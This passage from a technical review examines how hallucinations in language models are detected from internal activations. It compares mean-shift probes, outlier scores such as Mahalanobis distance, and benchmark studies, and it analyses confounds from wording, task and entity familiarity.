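Spilled energy also works much better when it is measured only on the answer tokens. This restriction raised the average AUROC by 24%, from at most 0.59 to 0.73. On open-ended tasks, a second language model had to find those tokens. On other tokens, the score raised false alarms, mostly at punctuation and at the beginnings of sentences, where many continuations are equally good. Such positions are typical of ordinary text, so a high score there reflects the choice between those continuations, not an unusual activation or an error. Isolating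 the answer is even harder in a biography, where the name of the university, the year and the thesis topic can each be wrong.

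## A shift in one direction instead of a distance

An outlier score can work only if wrong answers lie where right answers seldom do. The fifth reading of the claim, the truth direction, is that wrong answers lie in almost the same region as right ones but are all shifted slightly in the same direction. Each wrong answer would then look ordinary, and the shift would show up only in a comparison of labelled right and wrong answers.

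### The difference between two averages

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested this picture on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used TruthfulQA, the dialogue part of HaluEval, and FaithDial, a set of conversations in which replies should stick to supplied facts. They fed the models right and wrong answers from the datasets by teacher forcing, so the right answers may differ from the wrong ones in wording as well as in truth.

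For each answer, Lee and colleagues took the activation at the last token in the layer that worked best. They subtracted the average activation of the right answers from that of the wrong ones. The result, δ, is a list of about 4,000 numbers that gives the direction and size of the shift. They then fitted logistic regressions, which predict a label from a weighted sum of coordinates. The table gives the average AUROC over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

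| What the classifier uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along δ only | 0.834 |
| Position along δ and four other directions | 0.891 |
| All directions | 0.928 |
| All directions, with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| All directions except δ | 0.499 |

The result in the last row follows almost automatically from the method, so it doesn't prove that nothing else matters. Once δ is gone, the two classes have the same average in every direction, and a logistic regression fitted to them gives every coordinate a weight of zero. Removing δ would leave any difference in spread or shape intact, but this classifier would miss it.

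Other results are better evidence for the shift. Linear discriminant analysis, which assumes the classes differ only in their averages, reached 0.920 with a stabilised estimate of the covariance. A small neural network, which could also have used differences in shape, came within 0.002 of the penalised regression in all nine combinations. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, found similar results on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and four datasets. Linear probes had AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000, and neural networks improved on them by at most 0.010. The answers in that study also came from the datasets.

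Although the averages differ only along δ, other directions help because they share noise with it. Suppose one coordinate contains the shift plus some noise, and a second contains the same noise alone. The second contains no information about truth on its own, but subtracting it from the first removes the noise and leaves the shift.

The shift is modest. Along δ, the two averages are 1.16 standard deviations apart for Qwen on FaithDial and 1.69 apart for Mistral on TruthfulQA, with an average of 1.52. The direction accounts for less than 3% of the total variance in the activations, so methods based on finding the highest-variance directions can easily miss it. On TruthfulQA, a classifier had an AUROC of 0.926 using the five directions that best separated the labelled classes, but 0.795 using the five with the most variance. It needed 100 high-variance directions to match the first score.

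Penalised regressions also worked on 25 models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, with AUROCs between 0.865 and 0.979. Lee and colleagues did not test larger models.

### Why an outlier score misses the shift

An illustrative calculation shows how a classifier can easily detect a shift that an outlier score misses. It assumes 4,000 independent dimensions, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and bell-shaped distributions with the same spread for right and wrong answers. The right answers are centred on the origin, and the wrong ones are shifted by 1.5 along one direction.

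Along that direction, a random wrong answer exceeds a random right one by 1.5 on average, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is therefore:

AUROC = Φ(1.5 / √2) ≈ 0.86

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Now take the squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the right answers, which in these scaled dimensions is just the sum of the squared coordinates. For right answers it averages 4,000, with a standard deviation of √8,000 ≈ 89. The shift adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the average for wrong answers and barely changes the standard deviation. So:

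AUROC ≈ Φ(2.25 / √(8,000 + 8,009)) ≈ Φ(0.018) ≈ 0.51

Random variation in the other 3,999 dimensions is much larger than the 2.25 that the shift adds to the squared distance. A threshold that flags 5% of right answers would flag 5.3% of wrong ones. For Mahalanobis distance to reach an AUROC of 0.86, the shift would have to be nearly 12 standard deviations.

Keeping fewer directions helps, provided that the direction of the shift is among them.

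| Directions kept | AUROC of position along the shift | AUROC of Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 4,000 | 0.86 | 0.51 |

Even along a single direction, distance from the center is worse than position at identifying hallucinations, because it gives a right answer far out on one side the same score as a wrong answer equally far out on the other.

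The first formula predicts results on real activations fairly well. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) estimated a direction from 50 labelled science questions and tested it on Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The averages for right and wrong answers were about 0.7 standard deviations apart, for which the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.691. The measured AUROC was 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability of the answer. For Lee and colleagues' average shift of 1.52, the formula predicts 0.86, slightly above the 0.834 they measured.

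The result also holds for the stronger of their classifiers, a penalised regression with an AUROC of 0.952. If that AUROC came entirely from a shift, the shift would be 2.35 standard deviations in the best direction, and Mahalanobis distance would have an AUROC of 0.52.

Armstrong and colleagues also show that a large, consistent shift in a model's activations can be useless for detecting errors. They compared the direction from "no answer" to "right answer" with the direction from "wrong answer" to "right answer". The first was several times more consistent across questions. But when they used it to choose among four candidate answers in Gemma-2-2B, they got the right one only 27.6% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance. With the second direction, they got 66.5%. Adding any answer shifts the activation a long way, and only a small part of that shift depends on whether the answer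 is correct.

### The assumption of equal spread

The illustration assumes that right and wrong answers have the same spread, and its result is very sensitive to that assumption. If the standard deviation of wrong answers were 1% larger in every direction, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance would rise from 0.51 to 0.74. If it were 1% smaller, the AUROC would fall to 0.27. Real activations do not vary independently in 4,000 directions, so the effect would be weaker, but tiny differences in spread could still affect an outlier score more than the shift does.

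Lee and colleagues argue that right and wrong answers have nearly identical spreads. On TruthfulQA, they compared the variances of the two classes along each class's 20 main directions and found correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. However, the correlation would be the same if every variance in one class were 2% larger, so this test can't rule out the kind of difference that matters here.

Earlier results suggest that right and wrong answers also differ in spread, or in something else besides the shift, in some settings. If they differed only by a shift, Mahalanobis distance should give an AUROC near 0.5. This fits Agnimo and colleagues' results on PreciseWikiQA but not those on RAGTruth, which were far below 0.5, perhaps partly because of response length. A small shift is also unlikely to explain Yin and colleagues' success with local intrinsic dimension. The shift may therefore be the main difference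 between right and wrong answers that are supplied to a model, but there may be other differences when models write the text themselves.

### Detectors with two reference sets

Some detectors keep Mahalanobis distance but measure it twice, from a set of right answers and from a set of wrong ones. One of them is PALE, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, built in three steps:

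1. Prompt a strong language model to write a truthful answer and a hallucinated answer to each question.
2. Run both through the model under study, and fit one bell-shaped distribution to the activations of the truthful answers and another to those of the hallucinated ones, keeping five main directions for each.
3. Score a new answer by its distance from the hallucinated distribution minus its distance from the truthful one.

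By this formula, a low score is a sign of hallucination, although the paper's text describes it the other way round.

Suppose activations have one coordinate, with truthful answers centred on 0, hallucinated ones on 3, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. New answers at −3 and 3 are equally far from the truthful centre, so an outlier score based on that distance is the same for both. PALE's score subtracts the distance to the truthful centre from the distance to the hallucinated centre. This gives 6 − 3 = 3 for the first answer and 0 − 3 = −3 for the second, so PALE accepts the first and flags the second.

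This makes PALE a classifier. If both distributions have the same covariance matrix Σ and one squares the distances, most of the formula cancels:

D²(hallucinated) − D²(truthful) = 2 (μ_truthful − μ_hallucinated)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + constant

Subtracting one distance from the other leaves a weighted sum of the coordinates of the activation h, as in a linear probe. The random variation that obscured the shift in the illustration is in both distances, so it cancels, and the AUROC returns to 0.86.

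Li, Zhang and colleagues tested PALE on three models of about 7 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets. They counted an answer as truthful if its similarity to the reference answer scored above 0.5 on an automatic measure. AUROCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.85. On TruthfulQA, using both distributions raised the AUROC by an average of 11.7% over a version with only truthful examples, and by 39.0% over a version with only hallucinated examples. The truthful-only version is the closest to a real outlier test, so part of PALE's success comes from typicality, but the hallucinated examples add a good deal. PALE needs no human labels, but it still relies on labelled examples, with the labels coming from the prompts.

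In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use two distributions, one for right answers and one for wrong answers, to decide when a model should decline to answer. For each token, they record how much the feed-forward blocks contribute at each layer, how far the activation turns, and the angles it makes with the average activations of right and wrong answers. They compute the Mahalanobis distance to each distribution from these measurements (252 numbers for a model with 32 layers) rather than from the activations themselves. A classifier trained on labelled examples then combines both distances with the model's confidence.

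On six datasets with Gemma 3 4B, the method had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.41 to 0.69 for the token-level relative distance of Vazhentsev and colleagues and 0.53 to 0.71 for perplexity. The comparison favours the method that learned most directly from labels, and it does not show how much the second distribution helps.

Xu and colleagues describe right answers as in-distribution and wrong answers as out-of-distribution. They report that right answers lie closer to the in-distribution average, relative to the out-of-distribution average. They take this as support for their hypothesis that unfamiliar queries cause errors. But because they defined the two groups by correctness, the finding shows that right and wrong answers differ, not whether the questions behind the wrong answers were unfamiliar.

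### How far a direction carries over

If one direction separated right from wrong answers everywhere, researchers could learn it once and apply it without further labels, which would be almost as convenient as an outlier score. Researchers usually compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

Lee and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.12 between the shifts in different datasets. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.013 in absolute value, so the shifts are weakly related. The shifts in two halves of TruthfulQA with different categories of question had a cosine of 0.85. In the equal-spread illustration, the shift along another dataset's direction is the full shift multiplied by the cosine. A detector that uses that direction would have an AUROC of about 0.82 with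 a cosine of 0.85, and only 0.55 with a cosine of 0.12.

Lee and colleagues conclude that different kinds of hallucination shift activations in different directions. Their comparison can't establish this, because the two halves of TruthfulQA share a format and a writing style as well as a kind of error. Retraining the probes with 500 labelled examples from the new dataset helped only partly. On Mistral 7B, the retrained probes had an average AUROC of 0.70 on that dataset, compared with 0.93 for probes originally trained on it.

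The same problem appears when models write their own answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on ten datasets, using Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and their instruction-tuned versions, and counted every kind of error as a hallucination. The probes did very well on the dataset they were trained on. For the tuned Mistral, they had AUROCs of 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.92 on a set of maths problems when they read the last token of the answer itself, such as the end of "Hartford". On other datasets most of them beat chance, but they seldom beat a score based on the logits alone, which needs no training. When they did, it was mainly because the two datasets called for similar skills, such as recalling facts.

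Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found a similar pattern on seven datasets, using another model to judge the answers. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, both about general knowledge, had a cosine above 0.7 and worked on each other's data. Most other pairs had cosines below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues call near-orthogonal, though 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Their more telling result came from combining the directions from six datasets into a probe for the seventh. The combined probe did worse than one trained directly on the seventh dataset, even though they used labels from that dataset to choose the combination.

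A direction learned on one dataset can improve accuracy on another even when the cosine between the two datasets' directions is low. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Armstrong and colleagues found a cosine below 0.16 between the directions for general science questions and for high-school biology. The science direction still raised accuracy in biology by 20 percentage points over the model's own probabilities, while the biology direction did not raise it at all. The biology direction came from at most a few dozen examples, so noise in the estimate probably lowered the cosine. On TruthfulQA, the science direction raised accuracy by 5 points, and TruthfulQA's own direction raised it by 42.

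PALE is the most favourable case. For its Llama model, the average AUROC was 0.74 when the examples came from the dataset under test and 0.69 when they came from one of the other three. All four datasets consist of questions with short factual answers, and the same kind of prompt produced all the hallucinated examples, so this may again be transfer between similar tasks.

Changing who wrote the answers can matter as much as changing the task. In a small test with Qwen2.5 7B on TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues took the direction learned from supplied answers and applied it to 817 answers that the model had written itself. The AUROC was 0.477, compared with 0.943 for the best probe on supplied answers. The shift between the model's own right and wrong answers had a cosine of −0.095 with the shift for supplied answers. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar failure when they used their science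 direction to choose among five answers that a model had generated for each TriviaQA question. This method gave a right answer 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for greedy decoding and 46.7% for choosing a right answer whenever there was one.

### Is a displaced class out of distribution?

A defender of the outlier view can reply that a shift still makes wrong answers literally "out of distribution." If right answers follow one bell curve and wrong answers another, the wrong answers do not come from the distribution of right ones.

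The reply is sound for groups of answers, because a batch of wrong answers is an outlier among batches of right ones. In the 4,000-dimension illustration, suppose someone averages the activations of 100 wrong answers and compares the result with averages of 100 right answers. Averaging shrinks the random variation but doesn't change the shift, so Mahalanobis distance now has an AUROC of about 0.96.

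However, a hallucination detector usually has to judge a single answer, and a single wrong answer in the illustration is no more atypical than a right one. The reply would also make right answers out of distribution, since they don't come from the distribution of wrong ones. By the same standard, a photograph of a dog would be out of distribution for photographs of cats, and every two-class classifier would be an out-of-distribution detector.

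This approach needs a second distribution, made up of hallucinations that someone has labelled or told a model to write. The detector depends on those examples resembling the errors it will encounter, and the results on transfer suggest that they often won't. This limitation remains even if, as the defender could argue, PALE's score is close to the density ratio discussed earlier, which also compares two distributions.

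## Whether detectors respond to falsehood or to wording

Many studies, including Lee and colleagues' work on the mean shift, use answers from a dataset instead of from the model under test. This is convenient because the answers already have labels. But often people wrote the right answers and another language model wrote the wrong ones, so the two groups can differ in wording as well as in truth.

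Suppose every right answer in a dataset is a short phrase, such as "University of Rennes 1", and every wrong answer is a full sentence, such as "Martin Monperrus earned his doctorate from the University of Lille." A detector that recognises full sentences would have an AUROC of 1 on this dataset, even though it contains no information about where anyone earned a doctorate.

Teacher forcing, in which a model reads supplied text instead of generating its own, can confound falsehood with wording. The model's activations depend on everything about the text, including style and length, so a true sentence in an unfamiliar style can produce atypical activations. A probe trained on labelled examples may learn to recognise the style rather than falsehood. An outlier score can flag the true sentence even without labelled examples, because it responds to anything unusual.

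### Where the wrong answers come from

*HaluEval* (2023) instructed ChatGPT to write hallucinated answers, then filtered them to keep the most plausible. Other datasets alter correct text, but *UHGEval* (2023) objects that randomly altered text has a different distribution from the errors a model makes when it writes freely. In *RAGTruth* (2024), Niu, Wu and colleagues criticize artificial hallucinations on similar grounds, so they collected responses that models had written to ordinary prompts.

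*HalluMix* (2025) creates hallucinations by pairing summaries with unrelated documents. This removes differences in style, because the same summary can be accurate for one document and a hallucination for another. But a summary of the wrong document is much easier to spot than a summary with one wrong date, and a detector could succeed by comparing topics alone.

### A comparison of 22 detectors

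Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tried to measure how much of the reported progress comes from how researchers build their test sets. They ran 22 detectors on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the detectors on two of the datasets with eleven other open-weight models. The twelve models have 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

HaluEval, TruthfulQA, a medical dataset and a legal dataset supply the answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu class the other two datasets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as freely generated. As a control, they added a baseline that compares the wording of right and wrong answers without using activations. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal set, 0.71 on the medical set and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They argue that a detector with a similar score may be responding only to the text.

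The table shows the AUROC of six of the detectors on Llama-3.3-70B. DRIFT and SAPLMA are probes trained on answers labelled for correctness. DRIFT uses the changes in activations between four upper layers, and SAPLMA uses the last token's activation at one layer. The other four need no correctness labels. This version of HaloScope finds the main directions of variation in a set of activations and measures how much of a new activation lies outside them, so it is the closest of the six to a strict outlier score. EigenScore measures how much activations vary across several sampled answers. MIND is trained on labels derived from entropy.

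| Detector | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| EigenScore | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MIND | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that most detectors perform near chance once the artefacts are removed, and that only supervised probes work reliably. DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaged 0.88 on HaluBench across all twelve models. They say every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their own results include a score of 0.39 for the probe PRISM and 0.78 for a classifier trained on the variance of activations across ten sampled answers, a result they do not discuss.

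The clearest evidence for the wording confound is a second run of DRIFT on HaluEval, in which the model wrote its own answers and the AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. This result calls for some caution because the paper also gives figures of 0.91 and 0.64 for DRIFT on HaluEval without explaining the difference.

### Problems with the controls

The text baseline has a flaw. Hussain and Kantarcioglu define its score as the similarity between the wrong answer and the right one:

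score = similarity(wording of wrong answer, wording of right answer)

The baseline gives one number per pair, so it can't rank one answer in the pair above the other. If it instead compared each answer with the right one, every right answer would match itself perfectly and the AUROC would be close to 1 on every dataset. It is unclear how the published values arose. Either way, the baseline needs the right answer, which isn't available when a detector is in use. A better control would be a classifier trained on the text of single answers, with the same labels as the probe.

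HaluBench is also a poor example of free generation. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, describe how they built it:

| Source | Examples | Origin of the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 10,000 | ChatGPT, instructed to hallucinate |
| Four sets on finance, medicine and reading comprehension | 4,000 | GPT-4o, instructed to alter a right answer slightly |
| RAGTruth | 900 | Models answering ordinary prompts |

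Only 160 of HaluBench's hallucinations come from RAGTruth, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu's sample from HaluBench contains 250. At least 90 must therefore be wrong answers that a model wrote on instruction, and the real number is probably much higher. Their AUROC of 0.91 may partly reflect the artefact they wanted to exclude. Their text baseline also scored 0.77 on HaluBench. Two thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval, which could also explain why a DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval transferred fairly well to HaluBench, with an AUROC of 0.73.

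GPT-4o's slight alterations are a better test than HaluEval's wrong answers because they leave most of the wording intact. In one example, the question is which football team kicked the longest field goal, and the wrong answer is just "Rams". A probe that caught such errors could hardly be relying on style. But Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't give separate results for these alterations.

RAGTruth's responses are natural, but they come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three versions of Llama 2 rather than from Llama-3.3-70B. The human labels apply only to those responses, so the responses must have been fed to Llama-3.3-70B by teacher forcing. The poor results on RAGTruth are evidence that Llama-3.3-70B's activations contain little information about other models' errors, and weaker evidence that they contain little about its own.

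### The same detectors on a model's own answers

In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detectors on answers that each model wrote itself. They used four open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 17 datasets, and Llama-3.3-70B on seven of those datasets. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with the reference answers and labelled it as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and abstentions did not count.

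Because both studies used Llama-3.3-70B, their results on HaluEval and TruthfulQA can be compared directly.

| Detector | HaluEval, supplied answers | HaluEval, own answers | TruthfulQA, supplied answers | TruthfulQA, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| EigenScore | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

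Supplied answers therefore don't always make detectors look better. They helped DRIFT on HaluEval, but these four detectors did as well or better on the model's own answers. The reason is fairly clear for answer probability. A low probability for the model's own answer can mean that its predictions were split between alternatives, while a low probability for a supplied answer may only mean that the model would have worded it differently.

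EigenScore has a more basic problem with supplied answers. It depends on how much the model's sampled answers to a question vary, so it should be the same for a right and a wrong answer to that question. An AUROC of 0.50 on such pairs is built into the test, and does not show that the method fails in use. (This doesn't explain the 0.59 on TruthfulQA, where each question also has one right and one wrong answer.)

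The gap is just as large on RAGTruth. For the four smaller models, Li, Fang and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.78 for SAPLMA and 0.62 to 0.74 for perplexity. Perplexity ranks answers in the same order as the average token probability that Hussain and Kantarcioglu used. EigenScore was close to chance in both studies, at 0.53 to 0.56.

Some of the difference comes from the detectors themselves, not only from who wrote the answers, because each study built its own versions of several detectors. SAPLMA, for example, is a logistic regression in one and a small neural network in the other. MIND scored 0.63 to 0.84 on RAGTruth in OpenHalDet, but OpenHalDet trained it on correctness labels, so those scores are not evidence that detection works without labels.

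Li, Fang and colleagues also used the test labels to choose the direction of each score, so an AUROC of 0.43 becomes 0.57 and no AUROC can fall below 0.50. This matters most on small datasets. One of the coding sets has only 33 test answers for Llama-3.2-3B. If a third of them were hallucinations, a useless detector would average an AUROC of about 0.59 after this adjustment. The adjustment also hides whether hallucinations looked more or less typical than correct answers, which a test of the outlier view has to show.

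HaloScope remains the most relevant detector for that view. In OpenHalDet, it did poorly on RAGTruth even with help from labels (AUROC 0.57 to 0.61). These results may be unreliable, because HaloScope's scores for Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B are identical to two decimal places on nine of the 17 datasets, which suggests a copying error.

### Subject matter and task

Using a model's own answers removes the difference in authorship, but the wrong answers then tend to be about different questions from the right ones. A detector can therefore succeed by recognising hard questions or error-prone tasks, even if it gives true and false answers to the same question equal scores.

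The counts that Niu and colleagues report show how large this effect can be. In RAGTruth, 69% of the descriptions written from structured business data contain a hallucination, compared with about 30% of the summaries and answers. Consider a detector that flags every business description and nothing else. It catches 55.5% of the hallucinations and flags 19.2% of the sound responses. For a yes-or-no detector, the AUROC is:

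AUROC = (1 + share of hallucinations flagged − share of sound responses flagged) / 2 = (1 + 0.555 − 0.192) / 2 ≈ 0.68

A detector that only identifies whether an OpenAI model wrote the response does slightly better, at 0.70, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinated much less than the other four models. A detector that identifies both the task and the exact model, and ranks responses by the error rate of that combination, reaches 0.84 without checking any claims.

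These figures cast doubt on both high and low scores. In OpenHalDet, the model under test writes every response, but the type of task can still help predict errors. A detector that only recognised business descriptions among Llama 2 7B's responses in RAGTruth would reach an AUROC of 0.68, which is within the range that perplexity achieved in OpenHalDet. In PARALLAX, trained probes scored below 0.50, although learning to recognise which model wrote each response should have given them about 0.70. That experiment may have gone wrong, unless the 500 sampled responses came mostly from similar models.

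The distance scores on RAGTruth suggested that detectors can also use length as a shortcut, so a fair comparison has to match right and wrong answers by length too.

### Transfer to another language

Translation changes the wording of a question while keeping its subject. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) used 772 TruthfulQA questions in both English and Arabic, plus different Arabic questions from HalluScore. Six models with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters wrote their own answers, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers were factually correct.

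The detector extends HalluShift, which measures how activations and attention change from layer to layer and combines these measurements with token probabilities. A small neural network then learns from labelled answers. PARALLAX reduced HalluShift to a single similarity between two layers, which may be why HalluShift scored only 0.43 on TruthfulQA in that test. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models.

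| Tested on | Trained on English TruthfulQA | Trained on Arabic TruthfulQA | Trained on HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| English TruthfulQA | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| HalluScore | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

On average, detectors transferred better to new questions in Arabic than to the same questions in another language. If they responded mainly to falsehood, changing the language should have mattered less. But the results varied widely between models. When detectors trained on English were tested on Arabic, the AUROC was 0.78 for Phi-4-mini, as good as training on Arabic, but 0.43 for the Arabic-focused model SILMA.

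Alansari and colleagues got even this much transfer only after rescaling the measurements separately for each language, because token probabilities were systematically lower and more spread out in Arabic. An outlier score has the same problem. Suppose a measurement averages 10 in English and 16 in Arabic, with a standard deviation of 2 in both. A typical Arabic answer is then three standard deviations from the centre of an English reference set. Rescaling solves this, but it requires a batch of answers in the new language and a way to tell which batch a new answer belongs to. Rescaling by subject is harder, because answers don't divide neatly into subjects.

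### Comparing an answer with an altered copy

One way to remove the effect of subject matter without defining subjects is to change a fact in each answer and subtract the altered copy's score from the original's. Suppose a medical subject adds 10 to the raw score and a falsehood adds 1. A true medical answer scores 10 and a false everyday answer scores 1, so the raw score ranks them by subject. After subtraction, the true medical answer gets 10 − 11 = −1, because its altered copy is false. The false everyday answer gets 1 − 1 = 0, because its altered copy is still false, so it now correctly ranks higher than the true one.

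Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested a related detector that needs no correctness labels. It learns from the difference between the activations for an answer and for a copy with swapped names, changed numbers or reversed negations. Its AUROC was 0.68 on HaluBench, 0.57 on RAGTruth and 0.51 to 0.54 on the other four datasets. Removing the subject matter shared by the two versions therefore left little that could identify errors. However, the paper elsewhere reports AUROCs of 0.71 on TruthfulQA and 0.97 on HaluEval for the same method, so the result is hard to interpret. An automatic edit can also make the text awkward as well as false, and the difference then reflects both.

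### Which results are evidence of atypical activations

A test of the outlier view needs a stated reference set, a prediction made in advance about whether wrong answers will score higher or lower, and a comparison between right and wrong answers that are otherwise alike. The usual test designs only partly meet the last condition.

| Answers compared | Same author | Same question |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied right and wrong answers to each question | Often not | Yes |
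| A model's own answers to different questions | Yes | No |
| A model's own right and wrong answers to each question | Yes | Yes |

Yin and colleagues measured local intrinsic dimension on models' own answers to different questions. Their results are evidence that wrong answers look different from right ones, but the difference could come from the difficulty of the questions. Lee and colleagues supplied the model with right and wrong answers to the same questions. Those answers may still differ in style, and the direction learned from them did not work on answers that the model had written itself.

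Sampling several answers to each question and comparing the right ones with the wrong ones avoids both problems. None of the studies discussed so far did this with an outlier score. In the closest experiment, Armstrong and colleagues tried to pick the right answer from five that a model had written, but their trained direction did no better than greedy decoding. Comparing sampled answers works only for questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so it can't be used to study false answers that the model gives every time.

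## Unfamiliar names and rarely seen facts

Many questions that a model always gets wrong are about things it never learned. The outlier view should work best for these questions. Martin Monperrus's name is rare in most training text, so it might produce unusual activations, and a detector could then flag whatever the model writes about his doctorate. Activations do differ between familiar and unfamiliar names, at least in the models that researchers have examined. But a model whose activations distinguish unfamiliar names can also decline to answer, and then there is no hallucination to detect.

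### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a familiarity signal in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

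They used a sparse autoencoder to convert the activation at the last token of each name into a list of features. Each feature then received a score:

separation score = share of unknown names that activate the feature − share of known names that activate it

A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. For known-name features, they reversed the subtraction. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name and chose the top ones, which ruled out features that work only for songs or only for cities.

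In Gemma 2 2B, the chosen known-name feature is active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-name feature is active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The best features were in the middle layers.

Ferrando and colleagues then altered these features in the chat version of the model while it processed 100 questions about unknown names. Gemma 2 2B already refused some of these questions. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it refuse nearly all of them, and strengthening the known-name feature made refusals slightly rarer. For example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but invented an answer once the known-name feature was stronger. The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, so these tests don't show how much the features matter at their normal strength. Removing the unknown-name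 direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer, which is better evidence. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

The features also affect recall. Certain attention heads fetch facts about a name, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for known names.

Even so, an activation that marks a name as unknown may be typical rather than an outlier, because the model has produced similar ones for many other obscure names. Ferrando and colleagues needed labelled names to find the features, which the autoencoders had learned from ordinary pretraining text full of obscure names.

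### Refusal as the default

Researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own models. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and declines to answer. When the user asks about Michael Jordan, it answers "Basketball". The tracing suggests three steps:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
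2. A name activates unknown-name features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is familiar, known-name and known-answer features suppress both groups, and the model answers.

When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features for Michael Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. Weakening them for Michael Jordan sometimes produced words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the natural activations. So the three steps are only part of the mechanism.

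The default comes from chat training. Without the chat format, the same model continues "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

### A familiar name with a missing fact

A model that declines to answer by default can still answer wrongly when it recognises a name but lacks the fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Several known-answer features were active, and weakening them enough made the model decline to answer.

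The familiar name suppressed the refusal, but the model lacked the requested fact, so it produced a plausible guess. The hallucination occurred because something unfamiliar registered as familiar, which is the opposite of what the outlier view predicts. If the activations had looked like those for an unknown name, the model would probably have refused.

An outlier detector could misjudge both the Batkin question and the Karpathy question. If its reference set is questions the model answers correctly, the Batkin question should look atypical even though the model's refusal is sound, and the Karpathy question should look more normal even though the model's answer is false. This would fit Agnimo and colleagues' results on invented things, where Llama 2 7B's few sound responses were farther from the centre than its hallucinations.

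The Karpathy example is only a partial opposite, though, because the known-answer features were weaker than for Michael Jordan. Suppose their combined strength averages 10 for questions the model answers correctly, and the model answers whenever it exceeds 4. A hallucination might then occur at 5, which is high enough to prevent a refusal but unusually low for an answered question. An outlier score restricted to these features could detect it, but one that also covers thousands of other directions might miss it, for the same reason that Mahalanobis distance misses a small shift. We also can't tell from one example how common such intermediate cases are.

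Refusal is not the default in every model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 factual questions. By the model's own grading, it answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and refused the other 147. Every refused question was about a period after the model's training data ended. Kazei searched 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder and found one that triggers the opening words of a refusal, but none that marks wrong answers in general. The autoencoder reproduced only about half of the variation in the activations, so the search may have missed such a feature.

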